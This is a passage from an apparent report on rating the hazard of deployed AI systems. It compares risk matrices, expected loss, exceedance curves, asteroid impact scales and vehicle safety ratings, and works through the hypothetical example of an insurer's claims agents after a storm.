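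The identity is true by definition, so the three numbers can't be derived from it. It also leaves out harm without a failure, such as an unfair refund policy that the agent applies correctly, and Srivastava treats misuse separately. *S* has to be a real quantity like dollars or hours, because averaging level 1 with level 5 doesn't produce a meaningful level 3. For harms with only ordered levels, the last factor becomes the chance of reaching a given level. If 5% of harmful payment errors after the trigger would reach level 3, the chance per use of reaching level 3 is 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.4%. Srivastava says that nobody has validated the method.

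### Separating size from exposure

An avalanche's size class depends on the mass and speed of the snow, not on whether anyone is below. An AI failure has no mass to measure. A wrong medical answer does no harm until someone reads it, and the cost of a payment error depends on how much the agent is allowed to spend. If rating every harm required counting the people reached, size would include exposure, and the hazard rating would become a risk rating.

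There are at least three ways to draw the line, shown here for an error that makes the refund agent approve false claims:

| What the analyst assumes | Size for the refund agent | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One standard target, such as one account | $200, the largest refund without approval | Ignores how many accounts the failure can reach |
| Unlimited targets, until the system's own limits stop it | $50,000, the daily cap | Depends on limits that staff can change |
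| The people and money actually there that day | $9,000, if false claims come to that much | Changes with every rise or fall in custom |

The third figure includes exposure. It is useful to the retailer, but a company that supplies the model to thousands of retailers could not calculate it. The other two work as hazard ratings, and both are worth reporting. The standard target needs a definition, because the same wrong dose could harm a child more than an adult.

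For the second figure, the analyst treats permissions, copies and speed as part of the hazard, and the number of customers as exposure. The two overlap somewhat, because an operator runs more copies when more customers arrive. The analyst should state whether each quantity counts as hazard or exposure, and avoid counting the same customers in both size and exposure.

Raters should scrutinize limits as they would any other safeguard. Srivastava classifies potential consequences before taking any control into account, then counts only tested controls when estimating the consequences that remain. Without the cap, 1,000 copies that each paid ten $200 refunds an hour could lose $6 million in the three hours before someone noticed. The retailer should record that figure beside the $50,000, especially because its finance team sometimes raises the cap.

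Srivastava distinguishes several meanings of exposure. On a hypothetical day, the retailer sells $5 million of goods, and its agent decides refund claims worth $300,000. An error affects $20,000 of those claims, and the agent wrongly pays $9,000. Human staff would have wrongly paid $1,000 of that, so the AI's added loss is $8,000. The same failure could be reported as $5 million at risk or as an $8,000 loss.

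Mengesha and colleagues likewise estimate exposure separately from harm per unit of exposure. They would give no estimate if the plausible range for either quantity spans more than two orders of magnitude. In the financial column of the MIT FutureTech scale, levels 2, 3 and 4 each span two orders of magnitude, so a wider range would be too vague to determine a level.

### Typical, largest expected and worst conceivable size

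Failures of the same kind vary in size, and three figures describe the range. The *typical* size is the median among harmful failures. The *largest expected* size is one that few harmful failures would exceed under the rated conditions, with "few" defined in advance, for example as 1 in 100. The *worst conceivable* size is the greatest harm that anyone can describe a possible path to, however unlikely.

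The mean is a poor substitute for these when losses are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that rare, very large losses make up much of the total. A standard example is the Pareto distribution. If every harmful failure costs at least $1,000, the chance that one costs more than *x* dollars is (1,000/*x*)^α, and a smaller α means a heavier tail:

| α | Median loss | Mean loss | Loss that 1 in 100 exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
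| 1.3 | $1,700 | $4,300 | $34,600 |
| 1.2 | $1,780 | $6,000 | $46,400 |
| 1.1 | $1,880 | $11,000 | $65,800 |

The median barely changes between the rows, while the mean more than doubles. When α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite, though in practice the money available limits it.

Past records give a poor estimate of such a mean. When α is 1.2, the largest 1% of losses account for 46% of the total. An operator with 100 past failures has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of having seen no losses that large, in which case the expected average of its records is about $3,250 instead of $6,000. About 1 failure in 10,000 loses more than $2.2 million, and one loss of $2.2 million among the 100 would add about $22,000 to the average.

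A working cap makes the mean smaller and easier to estimate. If no failure could cost more than $50,000, the mean in the middle row would fall to about $3,700 and the median would stay the same. Nobody seems to have established that AI losses follow a Pareto distribution, but a fault shared by hundreds of copies is one reason to expect a heavy tail. Where no defensible distribution exists, Srivastava recommends *stressed loss*, the loss in a specified severe but plausible scenario. The analyst doesn't need to estimate a probability but has to list the assumptions.

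The largest expected size seems the best basis for a hazard level. It is also closest to avalanche practice, in which forecasters use the largest avalanche to be reckoned with. The table below applies the MIT FutureTech levels to three invented systems:

| System | Typical | Largest expected | Worst conceivable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund agent with a tested $50,000 cap | Level 1: one wrongful refund | Level 2: the full cap | Level 4: a thief uses it to copy 2 million customers' records |
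| Agent that switches power lines in one region | Level 2: a local outage | Level 3: a regional blackout with several deaths | Level 4: a national grid collapse |
| General-purpose chatbot | Level 1: a wrong answer | Level 3: dangerous medical advice that kills several people | Level 5: help with a weapon that kills millions |

Rating by the worst conceivable size would put the refund agent on the same level as the power agent, and with a little more imagination, all three would reach level 5. An operator could not use those ratings to decide where to put its best people. Capping the scale at the largest loss so far would be the opposite mistake, because the scale could not represent a larger failure. Barrett and colleagues warn against ignoring extreme scenarios just because nobody can measure their probability or consequences yet.

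One solution is to keep the catastrophic level but require the analyst to document how a failure could reach it. The analyst would name the weakness, the trigger, the permissions or abilities the system would need, and the safeguards that would have to fail, and would give evidence that each step is plausible. Barrett and colleagues list factors that should prompt analysts to look for such a path, including failures that could affect several critical services at once, small harms that accumulate across society, and systems with many possible uses beyond the intended one.

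If the analyst finds a possible path but cannot tell whether it is plausible, the analyst should leave the size open until someone investigates. For the chatbot, the entry might read "level 3, with level 5 unresolved because no one has yet tested whether it gives useful help with biological weapons". The developer would then know which test to run next, and readers would not mistake the 3 for an upper limit.

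## Combining likelihood and size into a hazard level

Once an operator has estimated how likely a failure is and how large it could be, it still has to turn the two estimates into a hazard level. Suppose one failure has a 50% chance of costing $2,000 this week, while another has a 0.1% chance of costing $1 million. Both have an expected loss of $1,000, though few operators would treat them alike. There are four common ways to combine the estimates:

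| Method | How it works | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup matrix | A table gives a level for each pair of categories | Judgements that no formula captures | Differences within a category |
| Product of scores | The analyst numbers the categories and multiplies the numbers | A rough order | The meaning of the numbers |
| Expected loss | The analyst multiplies probability by loss, in real units | Amounts that people can add up and compare with costs | Whether the loss would be common and small or rare and large |
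| Exceedance curve | The analyst plots the chance of losing at least each amount | The full range of sizes | A single answer |

Multiplying scores is the hardest method to defend. Categories such as low, medium and high have an order but no fixed distance between them, so the product of their numbers has no clear meaning. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, compares a car that leaks half a litre of oil every week with a plane that leaks 100 litres every six months. The car scores 2 for amount and 3 for frequency, for a product of 6. The plane scores 4 and 1, for a product of 4, even though it leaks 200 litres a year and the car leaks 26. (Krisper gives the car's total as about 100 litres, apparently by mistake.) The frequency scale has no category between "monthly" and "yearly", so another rater might choose "monthly" for the plane, which would raise its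 product to 8 and reverse the order.

Expected loss avoids this problem because dollars and probabilities are real quantities. However, it treats a rare disaster and a steady trickle of small losses as equal if their averages match. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay by a former ExxonMobil engineer for the AI safety organisation MIRI, reports that companies often calculate expected losses for financial risks. For injuries and deaths, they typically sort the risks into categories and work to bring each serious risk down to an acceptable level.

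An exceedance curve still shows the rare disaster. For the 0.1% failure, the curve would stay at 0.1% for every loss up to $1 million, while the curve for the 50% failure would drop to zero above $2,000. In a hypothetical asteroid exercise, NASA (2026) similarly calculated the probabilities of different damage sizes and numbers of people affected. Someone still has to decide which curves are acceptable. Krisper suggests stating in advance how large a loss is tolerable at each probability, for example at 10% and at 50%. Exceedance curves need the most evidence of the four methods, and an operator with three past failures can draw only a very uncertain one.

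### Cox's criticism of risk matrices

Matrices are the most popular of the four methods, and the best-known objections to them come from *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008). Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. It can also rate the smaller of two risks higher.

A two-by-two matrix illustrates how likelihood and severity can combine into a hazard level. Both are scored from 0 to 1, and the matrix splits each scale at 0.5. A hazard is high if both scores are above 0.5, medium if only one is, and low if neither is.

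| Likelihood | Severity | Matrix rating | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.15 | Medium | 0.09 |
| 0.4 | 0.35 | Low | 0.14 |

The hazard with the lower rating has a product about 50% larger. In both rows, the likelihood is 0.75 minus the severity. Of all the hazards that fit this equation, every medium one has a product below 0.125 and every low one has a product of at least 0.125. The matrix would therefore put every pair of one medium and one low hazard from this group in the wrong order, whereas a coin toss would get half of them right. Cox calls a matrix "worse than useless" in such cases.

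The problem arises when severe events are rarer than mild ones. In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) expect this in many real settings because people work hardest to prevent the worst events. This should also be true of AI deployments whose operators put their best safeguards on the most dangerous actions.

Cox also worked out what a matrix must look like to avoid the grossest errors. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains his three conditions for a matrix with green, yellow and red cells:

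- Every hazard in a red cell must have a larger product than every hazard in a green cell.
- A small increase in likelihood and severity must not move a hazard straight from green to red.
- Hazards with equal products should have the same colour, at least for red and green.

Only one colouring of a three-by-three matrix meets all three. The left column and bottom row are green, the top right cell is red, and the other three cells are yellow. Even this colouring ranks some hazards in neighbouring colours in the wrong order. With equal-width categories, a hazard with likelihood 0.99 and severity 0.3 is green, while one with 0.4 for both is yellow, although the first has a product of 0.30 and the second only 0.16. No colouring can remove these errors, because hazards with equal products lie on a curve and the cells have straight edges.

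Designers of risk matrices often fail to meet even the basic conditions. In a review of oil-industry papers, described in the petroleum engineering journal JPT, most matrices had inconsistent colours, with some red cells representing smaller risks than some yellow ones.

Vatanpour and colleagues checked how much Cox's problem matters in practice, using data on 12 infections that donated blood could carry in Canada. Frequency and severity were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81), so the conditions for the problem were present. The matrix still put the infections with larger calculated risks in the higher category, but its "low" category covered a thousandfold range of risks, from 0.003 to 3. The researchers had to generate extra hazards from a curve fitted to the data to produce a wrong order. The matrix rated two of these, with risks of 0.21 and 0.5, as medium, while it rated a real virus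 with a risk of 3 as low. The test is only partly independent, since the researchers assigned the severity numbers themselves.

### The defence of matrices, and some repairs

Defenders of matrices mostly value the discussion they prompt. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, says matrices help keep a workshop on track, give some consistency and direct decision-makers to the highest priorities. Vatanpour and colleagues would also keep them, as long as decisions don't rest on the result alone. Krisper would replace them with fully quantitative methods. Cox recommends using them with caution and explaining the judgements built into them, which is milder than his examples suggest.

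A better defence is that Cox's errors are errors only if the product of likelihood and severity is the right measure of risk. People may reasonably consider a small chance of 1,000 deaths worse than a larger chance of one death, even if the expected number of deaths is the same. A matrix can express that preference, unlike a product. The European avalanche matrix, whose levels come from forecasters' votes, does not follow a product. But this defence covers only deliberate departures from the product, and nobody would deliberately rank the 0.6 and 0.15 hazard above the 0.4 and 0.35 one, which is both larger and more serious in expectation.

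Several repairs make accidental errors less likely:

Levine, whose 2012 proposal Vatanpour and colleagues summarize, recommends logarithmic categories, which grow by a constant factor such as ten. Moving up one category in likelihood and down one in size then leaves the expected loss about the same, so cells of roughly equal risk lie along straight diagonals. The designer still has to assign levels that follow these diagonals. The blood matrix had logarithmic categories, but it rated some cells low and others medium even though the low-rated cells were on higher-risk diagonals.

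In Alberta, Canada, drinking-water planners assign numbers to frequency and consequence in advance, then multiply them to place each risk in the matrix. This probably prevents the worst ranking errors, but it makes every rating depend on the numbers chosen.

**Labels that show the real steps.** In *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (2021), Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues tested how members of the British public read matrices of hypothetical flood risks. Each category stood for a likelihood or impact five times that of the one before. In an experiment with 1,273 people, those who saw the labels 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 answered an average of 10.4 out of 18 comparison questions correctly, compared with 7.6 for those who saw 1 to 5. The benefit remained when the researchers excluded questions that people could answer by reading off the labels. In an earlier experiment, people did no better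 with an ordinary matrix than with a short paragraph of text. Professional risk managers might do better, but an AI operator's customers are probably more like the people in this study.

Each likelihood in a hazard matrix needs a stated unit and period. MIRI's essay places human extinction from AI on an enlarged industrial matrix, using the 5–10% median estimate from a 2023 survey of AI experts. The other entries are yearly risks from single pieces of equipment, such as a 1-in-1,000 chance that a heat exchanger explodes. The essay acknowledges that its AI figure covers a whole field and isn't tied to a particular year, so the entries are not directly comparable.

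The AI field still multiplies judged scores. In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) list 57 ways in which tests of language models can mislead their users. They multiply the severity of each failure, between 0 and 1, by a likelihood that starts at 1 and falls with each safeguard. For a failure of severity 0.8, one safeguard reduces the product from 0.8 to 0.24, which earns the test 0.56 points. When five of the researchers scored the same test separately, they agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.53). Adding the points also lets minor repairs make up for a major gap. A failure of severity 1 could make the test useless, but removing it earns no more than removing four failures of severity 0.25.

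Wisakanto and colleagues use bands that span orders of magnitude for both likelihood and severity, because AI lacks the failure records needed to estimate precise probabilities. These bands seem a better starting point for a hazard matrix because they keep real units and allow for uncertainty.

### Comparing an asteroid with the background

Astronomers use one scale to describe impact risk to the public and another for specialists. The public one is the Torino scale, which astronomers at MIT created in 1999. It runs from 0 (virtually no risk) to 10 (a certain global catastrophe). *Impact risk scale revised* (Adler, 2005) reports that astronomers reworded the scale in 2005 to inform people without alarming them needlessly.

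The Torino level depends on the probability and energy of an impact, much as a matrix level depends on likelihood and size. Chesley, Chodas and colleagues (2002), in *Quantifying the Risk Posed by Potential Earth Impacts*, consider this suitable for the public but too coarse for specialists. An impact in 90 days gets the same level as one in 90 years, and any object with an energy below one megaton of TNT gets 0, even if it is certain to hit. They proposed the Palermo scale for specialists:

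Palermo value = log₁₀ [*p* / (*f* × *T*)]

Here *p* is the probability of the impact and *T* is the number of years until it. The background rate *f* is the average number of asteroid or comet impacts on Earth per year with at least the same energy. The researchers estimate it as 0.03 × *E*^(−0.8), where *E* is the energy in megatons. A value of 0 means the impact is as likely as a random one of at least that energy before the same date. A value of −2 means it is a hundredth as likely, and +2 means it is a hundred times as likely.

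Two early estimates show what the Palermo scale adds:

| | Asteroid 1997 XF11 in 2040 | Object 2000 SG344 in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of impact | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Energy | 240,000 megatons | 1.1 megatons |
| Expected energy | 4.9 megatons | 0.002 megatons |
| Torino level | 1 | 1 |
| Palermo value | −0.45 | −2.59 |

SG344 was 100 times more likely to hit than XF11, but it stood out much less from the background because small impacts are common. Both had the same Torino level. Archival images later ruled out an XF11 impact. The Palermo value also depends on the time until impact. Chesley and colleagues consider a one-in-a-million chance that the asteroid Eros hits Earth about a million years from now. Its expected energy is 160 megatons, far more than XF11's, but its Palermo value is only −3.9 because many large impacts will probably happen before then.

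Asteroid ratings can change quickly. According to Asteroid Day's *Asteroids and the Formation of the Solar System*, Apophis, discovered in 2004, reached Torino 4 and Palermo 1.10 for a possible impact in 2029 before further observations lowered both ratings. Asteroid 2024 YR4 reached Torino 3 in January 2025 for a possible impact in 2032. Its estimated chance of impact peaked at about 3% in February, with a Palermo value just below 0. By the end of that month, it was back at Torino 0.

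A rise like this can happen even though the asteroid's path stays the same. Suppose astronomers know only that an asteroid will pass through one of 100 equally likely places, and Earth occupies one of them. The chance of impact is 1%. If new observations rule out 70 of the empty places, the chance rises to 1 in 30, or 3.3%. If later observations rule out Earth's place, the chance drops to zero. An AI rating could rise and fall in the same way, for example when engineers trace a fault to one of three updates and then clear that update. Both ratings would have been reasonable when issued.

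Comparing hazards with a background rate would help AI operators see whether conditions are worse than usual, but it requires a long, stable record. Astronomers derive their background rate largely from craters on the moon. An AI operator with two years of logs cannot estimate how often a once-in-20-years failure happens, and its system may have changed completely in those two years. The operator could make the comparison for common failures and omit it for rare ones.

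### Vehicle ratings and failure mode analysis

ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctions in road vehicles, combines three ratings. *Severity* is how badly the malfunction could injure people. *Exposure* is how often or for how long the vehicle is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous. It does not mean the people, money or systems a failure could reach. *Controllability* is whether the driver or others could still avoid the harm, and the rating is higher if they probably could not.

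Severity and controllability go up to 3, and exposure goes up to 4. As Krisper describes it, engineers add the three ratings. A total of 6 or less requires only ordinary quality management. Totals of 7, 8, 9 and 10 correspond to four automotive safety integrity levels, from A to D, with increasingly strict requirements. The level determines how much work engineers must do to prevent the part from failing, but the chance that it fails is not one of the ratings.

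Adding makes more sense here than multiplying because the scales are roughly logarithmic, and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the quantities behind them. However, Krisper says that moving down one level, from D to C, can halve the development effort. An engineer might make that move without changing the car, by measuring exposure in hours per year instead of occasions per year.

Controllability is the most useful part of the vehicle standard to borrow for AI. If an agent drafts payments and a person releases them, that person may catch a mistake. During a surge they may have no time to look, so the rating should rise even if the agent is no more likely to fail. The vehicle standard leaves out the chance of failure, but a hazard rating for next week has to include it because the operator is already running the system.

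Failure mode and effects analysis, which lists how each part of a system could fail, usually has its own score. Analysts rate severity, occurrence and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply them to get a *risk priority number*. These are invented entries for an agent that handles insurance claims:

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends a customer's medical file to a stranger | 9 | 2 | 4 | 72 |
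| Gets the customer's name wrong in a letter | 2 | 9 | 4 | 72 |

A manager who sorts the list by priority number would see no reason to deal with the medical file first. The score also rises unevenly, since raising a rating from 1 to 2 doubles it, while raising a rating from 9 to 10 adds only 11%. Krisper further objects that easier detection greatly lowers the score without making the hazard less severe. That objection is fair if staff detect the failure only after the harm. In the medical file case, detection would prevent the harm only if it came before the agent pressed send.

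The list of failures, causes and controls is still useful. An operator can keep the three columns, sort by severity first, and leave out the product.

### A claims insurer before and after a storm

A hypothetical insurer runs 400 AI agents that settle claims. Each can pay up to $20,000 a week without approval. In a quiet week, there is a 2% chance of an event in which four agents wrongly pay the full amount. The loss would be $80,000, so the expected loss is 0.02 × $80,000 = $1,600. After a storm, many unfamiliar damage reports arrive and the staff who supervise the agents are busy. The chance of an event rises to 20%, and 200 agents would wrongly pay the full amount. The loss would be $4 million, so the expected loss is 0.20 × $4 million = $800,000.

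The insurer publishes this matrix before making any estimates. It is an illustration with steps of about ten in both directions:

| Chance of an event in the week | Loss under $100,000 | $100,000 to under $1 million | $1 million or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 1% to under 10% | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Under 1% | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The quiet week is level 2, and the week after the storm is level 5. Both estimates are uncertain, so the insurer also records a plausible range for each:

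| | Quiet week | After the storm |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an event | 2% (1% to 4%) | 20% (8% to 40%) |
| Agents affected | 4 (2 to 10) | 200 (60 to 400) |
| Loss | $80,000 ($40,000 to $200,000) | $4 million ($1.2 million to $8 million) |
| Expected loss | $1,600 ($400 to $8,000) | $800,000 ($96,000 to $3.2 million) |
| Hazard level | 2 (2 to 3) | 5 (4 to 5) |

The ranges for expected loss are wide, partly because they assume that both estimates are off in the same direction. But the lowest expected loss after the storm is still 12 times the highest in the quiet week, and the two ranges of hazard levels do not overlap, so the insurer can be confident that the hazard has risen without knowing exactly how much.

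The expected loss has risen 500-fold, because an event is 10 times more likely and 50 times larger. The level has risen by three steps of very roughly tenfold each, or about 1,000-fold, which is close enough for a warning. But a reader who doesn't know how the matrix works could easily think level 5 is two and a half times as bad as level 2, so the insurer should print the expected losses beside the levels.

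The matrix is also unevenly sensitive to the number of agents affected. If the event affected five agents in the quiet week instead of four, the loss would reach $100,000 and the level would rise to 3, although the expected loss would grow by only a quarter. After the storm, the level would stay at 5 whether the event affected 50 agents or all 400.

An exceedance curve would reveal more about the worst outcomes. Suppose a closer look shows that 200 agents is only an average. There is a 10% chance that an event affects 100 agents, a 5% chance that it affects 200, and a 5% chance that it affects all 400. The total chance is still 20% and the expected loss is still $800,000, but the insurer now has this curve:

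| Loss of at least | Chance in the week after the storm |
|---|---|
| $2 million | 20% |
| $4 million | 10% |
| $8 million | 5% |

If the insurer's reserves could cover $5 million, the 5% in the last row would be the most important number in the assessment, but neither the hazard level nor the expected loss shows it.

The insurer could also compare the risk with its background level, as the Palermo scale does. If the insurer estimates from its records that a loss of $4 million or more has a 0.1% chance in an average week, then the 20% chance after the storm is 200 times the background, which gives a value of log₁₀(200) = 2.3. This would help staff who are used to a hazard level of 4 or 5 every storm season notice an unusual week. The value couldn't replace the hazard level, because a trivial failure that was 200 times more likely than usual would also get 2.3.

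### Rating several failure types at once

A deployment can usually fail in several ways. Suppose the insurer rates five possible failures after the storm: wrongful payments at level 5, slow replies at level 2, and three minor faults at level 1. The average is 2, the same as the level in the quiet week. If the insurer added five more level 1 faults, the average would fall to 1.5, so a more thorough analysis would make the deployment look less hazardous.

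Taking the highest level, here 5, avoids this. It is a sensible default, but it can miss a hazard that builds up from many moderate failures. Suppose a different week has ten failure types, each with a 3% chance of costing $500,000. Each is level 3, so both the highest and the average are 3. The real hazard depends on how the failures are related:

- If they are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. A 26% chance of losing $500,000 or more is level 4.
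- If one trigger causes all ten, there is a 3% chance of losing $5 million, which is also level 4.

The expected loss is $150,000 either way. The insurer cannot find the higher level from the levels alone and has to go back to the probabilities and losses. According to an ISO standard on risk assessment, quoted by Vatanpour and colleagues, nobody can say how many low risks in a matrix make a medium one.

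The Palermo scale can combine several possible impacts correctly because each value is the logarithm of a ratio. Observations of asteroid 2001 VK5 in November 2001 left open eight possible impacts between 2011 and 2045, which later observations ruled out. The most threatening had a Palermo value of −0.62. Chesley and colleagues added the eight ratios and took the logarithm of the total, which gave −0.52 for the asteroid as a whole. Adding the Palermo values themselves would have produced a large negative number, wrongly implying that the eight possible impacts together were less hazardous than one of them alone.

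Adding up different kinds of harm, such as lost money and injuries, requires putting a price on injuries that people may not accept. The insurer could instead combine failures within each kind of harm, rate each kind separately and report the highest level. Some harms may deserve a fixed limit regardless of the total. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they looked at, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against certain unacceptable events. The insurer might, for example, require a person's approval before any agent cancels a customer's medical cover, however low the overall rating.

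The published rating for the week after the storm could read: "Level 5, range 4 to 5, because of wrongful payments after unfamiliar damage reports. Slow replies are level 2, and three other faults are level 1." Staff would know which failure to prevent first, and a later reviewer could check each estimate separately.

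## Acting on a rating and revising it

The insurer's short rating for the week after the storm gave a level and the failures behind it. Whoever has to act on it also needs to know which agents it covers, when it expires, how good the evidence is and what would change it. A complete entry could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Level | 5 (range 4 to 5) with the usual payment limits |
| Failure types | Wrongful payments after unfamiliar damage reports, level 5; slow replies, level 2; three minor faults, level 1 |
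| Deployments | All 400 claims agents, with Monday's model version and instructions |
| Period | Monday 8 a.m. to the following Monday 8 a.m. |
| Confidence | Moderate for the chance of an event; low for the number of agents affected, because the estimate rests on one earlier storm |
| Would lead to a pause | Two wrongful payments with the same cause in one day |
| Would lower the level | No errors in 300 randomly chosen storm claims |

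The confidence entry is separate from the range because a range based on a single storm could itself be wrong.

The words "with the usual payment limits" matter because an operator can change the hazard it has just rated. If the insurer cuts each agent's weekly limit from $20,000 to $2,000, an event with 200 agents would cost $400,000 instead of $4 million, and the level would fall from 5 to 4. If staff then restored the $20,000 limit because the level was only 4, the level would return to 5. The insurer should therefore publish the level both with and without its measures, and use the level without them to decide which measures to take.

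### Tying actions to levels

If the insurer agrees on its actions beforehand, staff don't have to debate them during a surge. In this illustration, each level includes the actions for lower levels:

| Level before any action | Action |
|---|---|
| 1 | Normal operation |
| 2 | Staff check a random sample of payments each day |
| 3 | Engineers delay any update that doesn't repair a known fault |
| 4 | Each agent's weekly limit falls to $10,000, and extra staff review payments |
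| 5 | The limit falls to $2,000, and a named manager can pause all the agents |

A higher hazard level should never lead to a weaker action. Banerjee and Raju point out that fixed thresholds can guarantee this, while a learned policy may not.

The possible actions work in different ways:

| Action | What it lowers | Possible side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cut payment limits | Hazard, by making failures smaller | Staff have to approve more claims |
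| Run fewer copies | Hazard, because fewer agents can fail together | Customers wait longer |
| Add human review | Hazard, if reviewers catch errors before payment | The storm may overload the reviewers too |
| Delay an update | Hazard, by removing a trigger | A useful repair may arrive late |
| Pause the agents | Hazard, almost to zero | All claims go to staff |
| Send urgent medical claims to staff | Exposure only | Staff have less time for review |
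| Insure against wrongful payments | Vulnerability only | Managers may become less careful |

Running fewer copies is a weak measure here. If half the agents still failed, the insurer would have to run fewer than 100 to bring the possible loss below $1 million.

The hazard level should stay the same after the insurer sends medical claims to staff, because the agents are no less likely to fail on the remaining claims. If the level dropped, a manager might conclude that the agents were safe and send the medical claims back to them.

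### The cost of false and missed alarms

A simple rule for deciding whether to act compares the loss it would avoid with its cost:

Act if *p* × *L* > *C*

Here *p* is the probability of failure, *L* is the loss that the action would avoid, and *C* is the cost of acting. After the storm, *p* is 20%. Cutting the limit to $2,000 would avoid $3.6 million of the $4 million loss. Suppose the cut costs $60,000 in overtime. The expected saving is 0.20 × $3.6 million = $720,000, so the insurer should cut the limit. In a quiet week, the expected saving would be only 0.02 × $72,000 = $1,440, so the insurer should not cut it.

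Even after the storm, no event would follow in four out of five such weeks. The insurer would still have been right to make those cuts, although they would look like false alarms. With these figures, one missed alarm costs as much as 60 false ones, so acting is worthwhile whenever *p* exceeds $60,000 ÷ $3.6 million, or 1.7%.

The insurer doesn't need a precise estimate either. At the low end of its ranges, an event has an 8% chance and affects 60 agents. The cut would save $1.08 million if the event happened, so its expected saving is about $86,000, which is still more than the cut costs.

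A stronger action has to justify its additional cost. Once the limit is $2,000, a pause would avoid only the remaining $400,000 loss. At a 20% chance of an event, that is worth $80,000, so a pause that costs another $300,000 isn't worthwhile. But if the first wrongful payments raised the chance to 90%, the pause would be worth $360,000 and the insurer should order it.

The rule uses expected loss, so it is too permissive where a single large loss could ruin the company. Frequent false alarms can make staff slower to respond, and the insurer should include that effect in *C*.

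### When to revise a rating

A fixed review date ensures that somebody rechecks the rating even if nothing seems to have happened. It suits slow changes, such as a gradual shift in the types of claims, but it would have been too slow for the San Francisco blackout, when less than an hour passed between the rise in requests and Waymo's suspension of service.

An operator can also revise the rating after named events, such as an update, a storm warning or a first failure. This takes little time or effort, provided someone has listed the event and recognizes it when it happens. Staff at Anthropic did not at first recognize the load-balancing change of August 2025 as such an event.

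Continuous estimation can respond within minutes, but only to what the operator measures. It also creates more opportunities for false alarms. If software checks the system every five minutes and each check has a 0.1% chance of raising one, the chance of at least one false alarm in a day is about 25%.

These methods work well together. A rating could expire on a fixed date, named events could prompt an earlier review, and automatic signals could raise the level immediately but never lower it.

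### CENTRY's method for continuous estimation

Banerjee and Raju's CENTRY is a detailed proposal for estimating risk continuously. The software treats an AI system as a black box and observes only its inputs and outputs. It explains them with four hidden, or *latent*, states. One changes quickly and describes the current interaction. The other three change slowly and represent the risk from the system's data, hardware and model. For each interaction, the software goes through these steps:

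1. **Predict.** It assigns probabilities to the possible inputs and responses.
2. **Measure surprise.** It calculates −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability it had given to what actually happened. Surprise prompts closer inspection but isn't a measure of risk, since an unusual answer may be harmless and a familiar one harmful.
3. **Explain.** It estimates a mean and a variance for each latent state from all interactions and interventions so far. It turns the three slow states into ratings between 0 and 1 and compares each with a threshold.
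4. **Act.** If a rating is too high, it changes that part of the system, for example by removing a data source, limiting computing power or requiring human approval.
5. **Learn.** It adjusts its model to fit the new observation without departing too far from its earlier estimate. It also adjusts its rules for acting, weighing predicted risk against the cost of intervening. The updated model makes the next prediction.

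Banerjee and Raju illustrate this with an assistant that gives clinicians information about medicines. The assistant normally answers cautiously, and CENTRY assigns a 96% probability to a cautious answer. This time the assistant says that a combination of two medicines needs no special review or monitoring. The surprise is −ln(0.04) = 3.2, above the alert threshold of 2.5.

CENTRY then estimates the latent state for data risk, with a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.25. In this example, the rating is the probability that the state is above zero, which is 0.98, against a threshold of 0.3. The hardware and model ratings are 0.01 and 0.04, below their thresholds of 0.2. Because the data rating exceeds 0.9, CENTRY takes its strongest action on data, disconnecting a poorly sourced reference and requiring two approved sources to agree before the assistant can give a confident answer.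 It predicts that the data rating will then fall to 0.02. Nobody has established that the original answer was wrong, but Banerjee and Raju argue that the action is justified partly because it is easy to reverse.

All of these numbers are invented, and Banerjee and Raju report no experimental tests on large AI systems or standard datasets. They propose some, such as degrading one component to see whether the right rating rises. For now, the support consists of the 28 theorems they state, each of which depends on assumptions that an operator would have to check.

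Under one theorem, for example, all three risks will probably stay within their limits over a set number of steps if CENTRY's estimates of the chance of exceeding those limits are accurate enough. For 95% confidence over 1,000 steps, with the 5% allowance divided evenly across risks and steps, the chance of each risk exceeding its limit at each step must be no more than 0.05 ÷ 3,000, or 1 in 60,000. An operator would need a very long record to check such a small probability.

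CENTRY's ratings also can't replace a hazard level. The 0.98 in the example is a degree of confidence that data risk is elevated and doesn't measure how much harm could follow. CENTRY has no latent states for human oversight or outside tools, so it could attribute a problem caused by overloaded reviewers to the model or the data. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that three components are only a first approximation.

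### Failure budgets

A failure budget is a simpler way to decide when to act. Bajaj defines it as the largest acceptable number of failures per 1,000 requests, after weighting them by severity. A critical failure counts as 3, a high-severity one as 2, a medium one as 1 and a low one as 0.5. The budget depends on the use:

| Use | Weighted failures allowed per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
| Critical decisions, such as credit or medical triage | 1 |
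| Customer service | 5 |
| Internal work, such as document search | 20 |
| Experiments | 100 |

The share of the budget used determines the status. Below 50% is "healthy", 50% to 80% is "elevated", 80% to 100% is "warning", and above 100% is "breached".

Bajaj's example contains a mistake. A credit system handles 100,000 requests in a month and has one critical and one high-severity failure, for a weighted total of 5. Its budget is 100, so it has used 5% and is "healthy". Bajaj's table gives 50% and "warning", although 50% would only be "elevated".

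The correct calculation also shows how lenient the bands can be. The system would have used 48% of its budget after 16 critical failures in credit decisions, and would still be rated "healthy".

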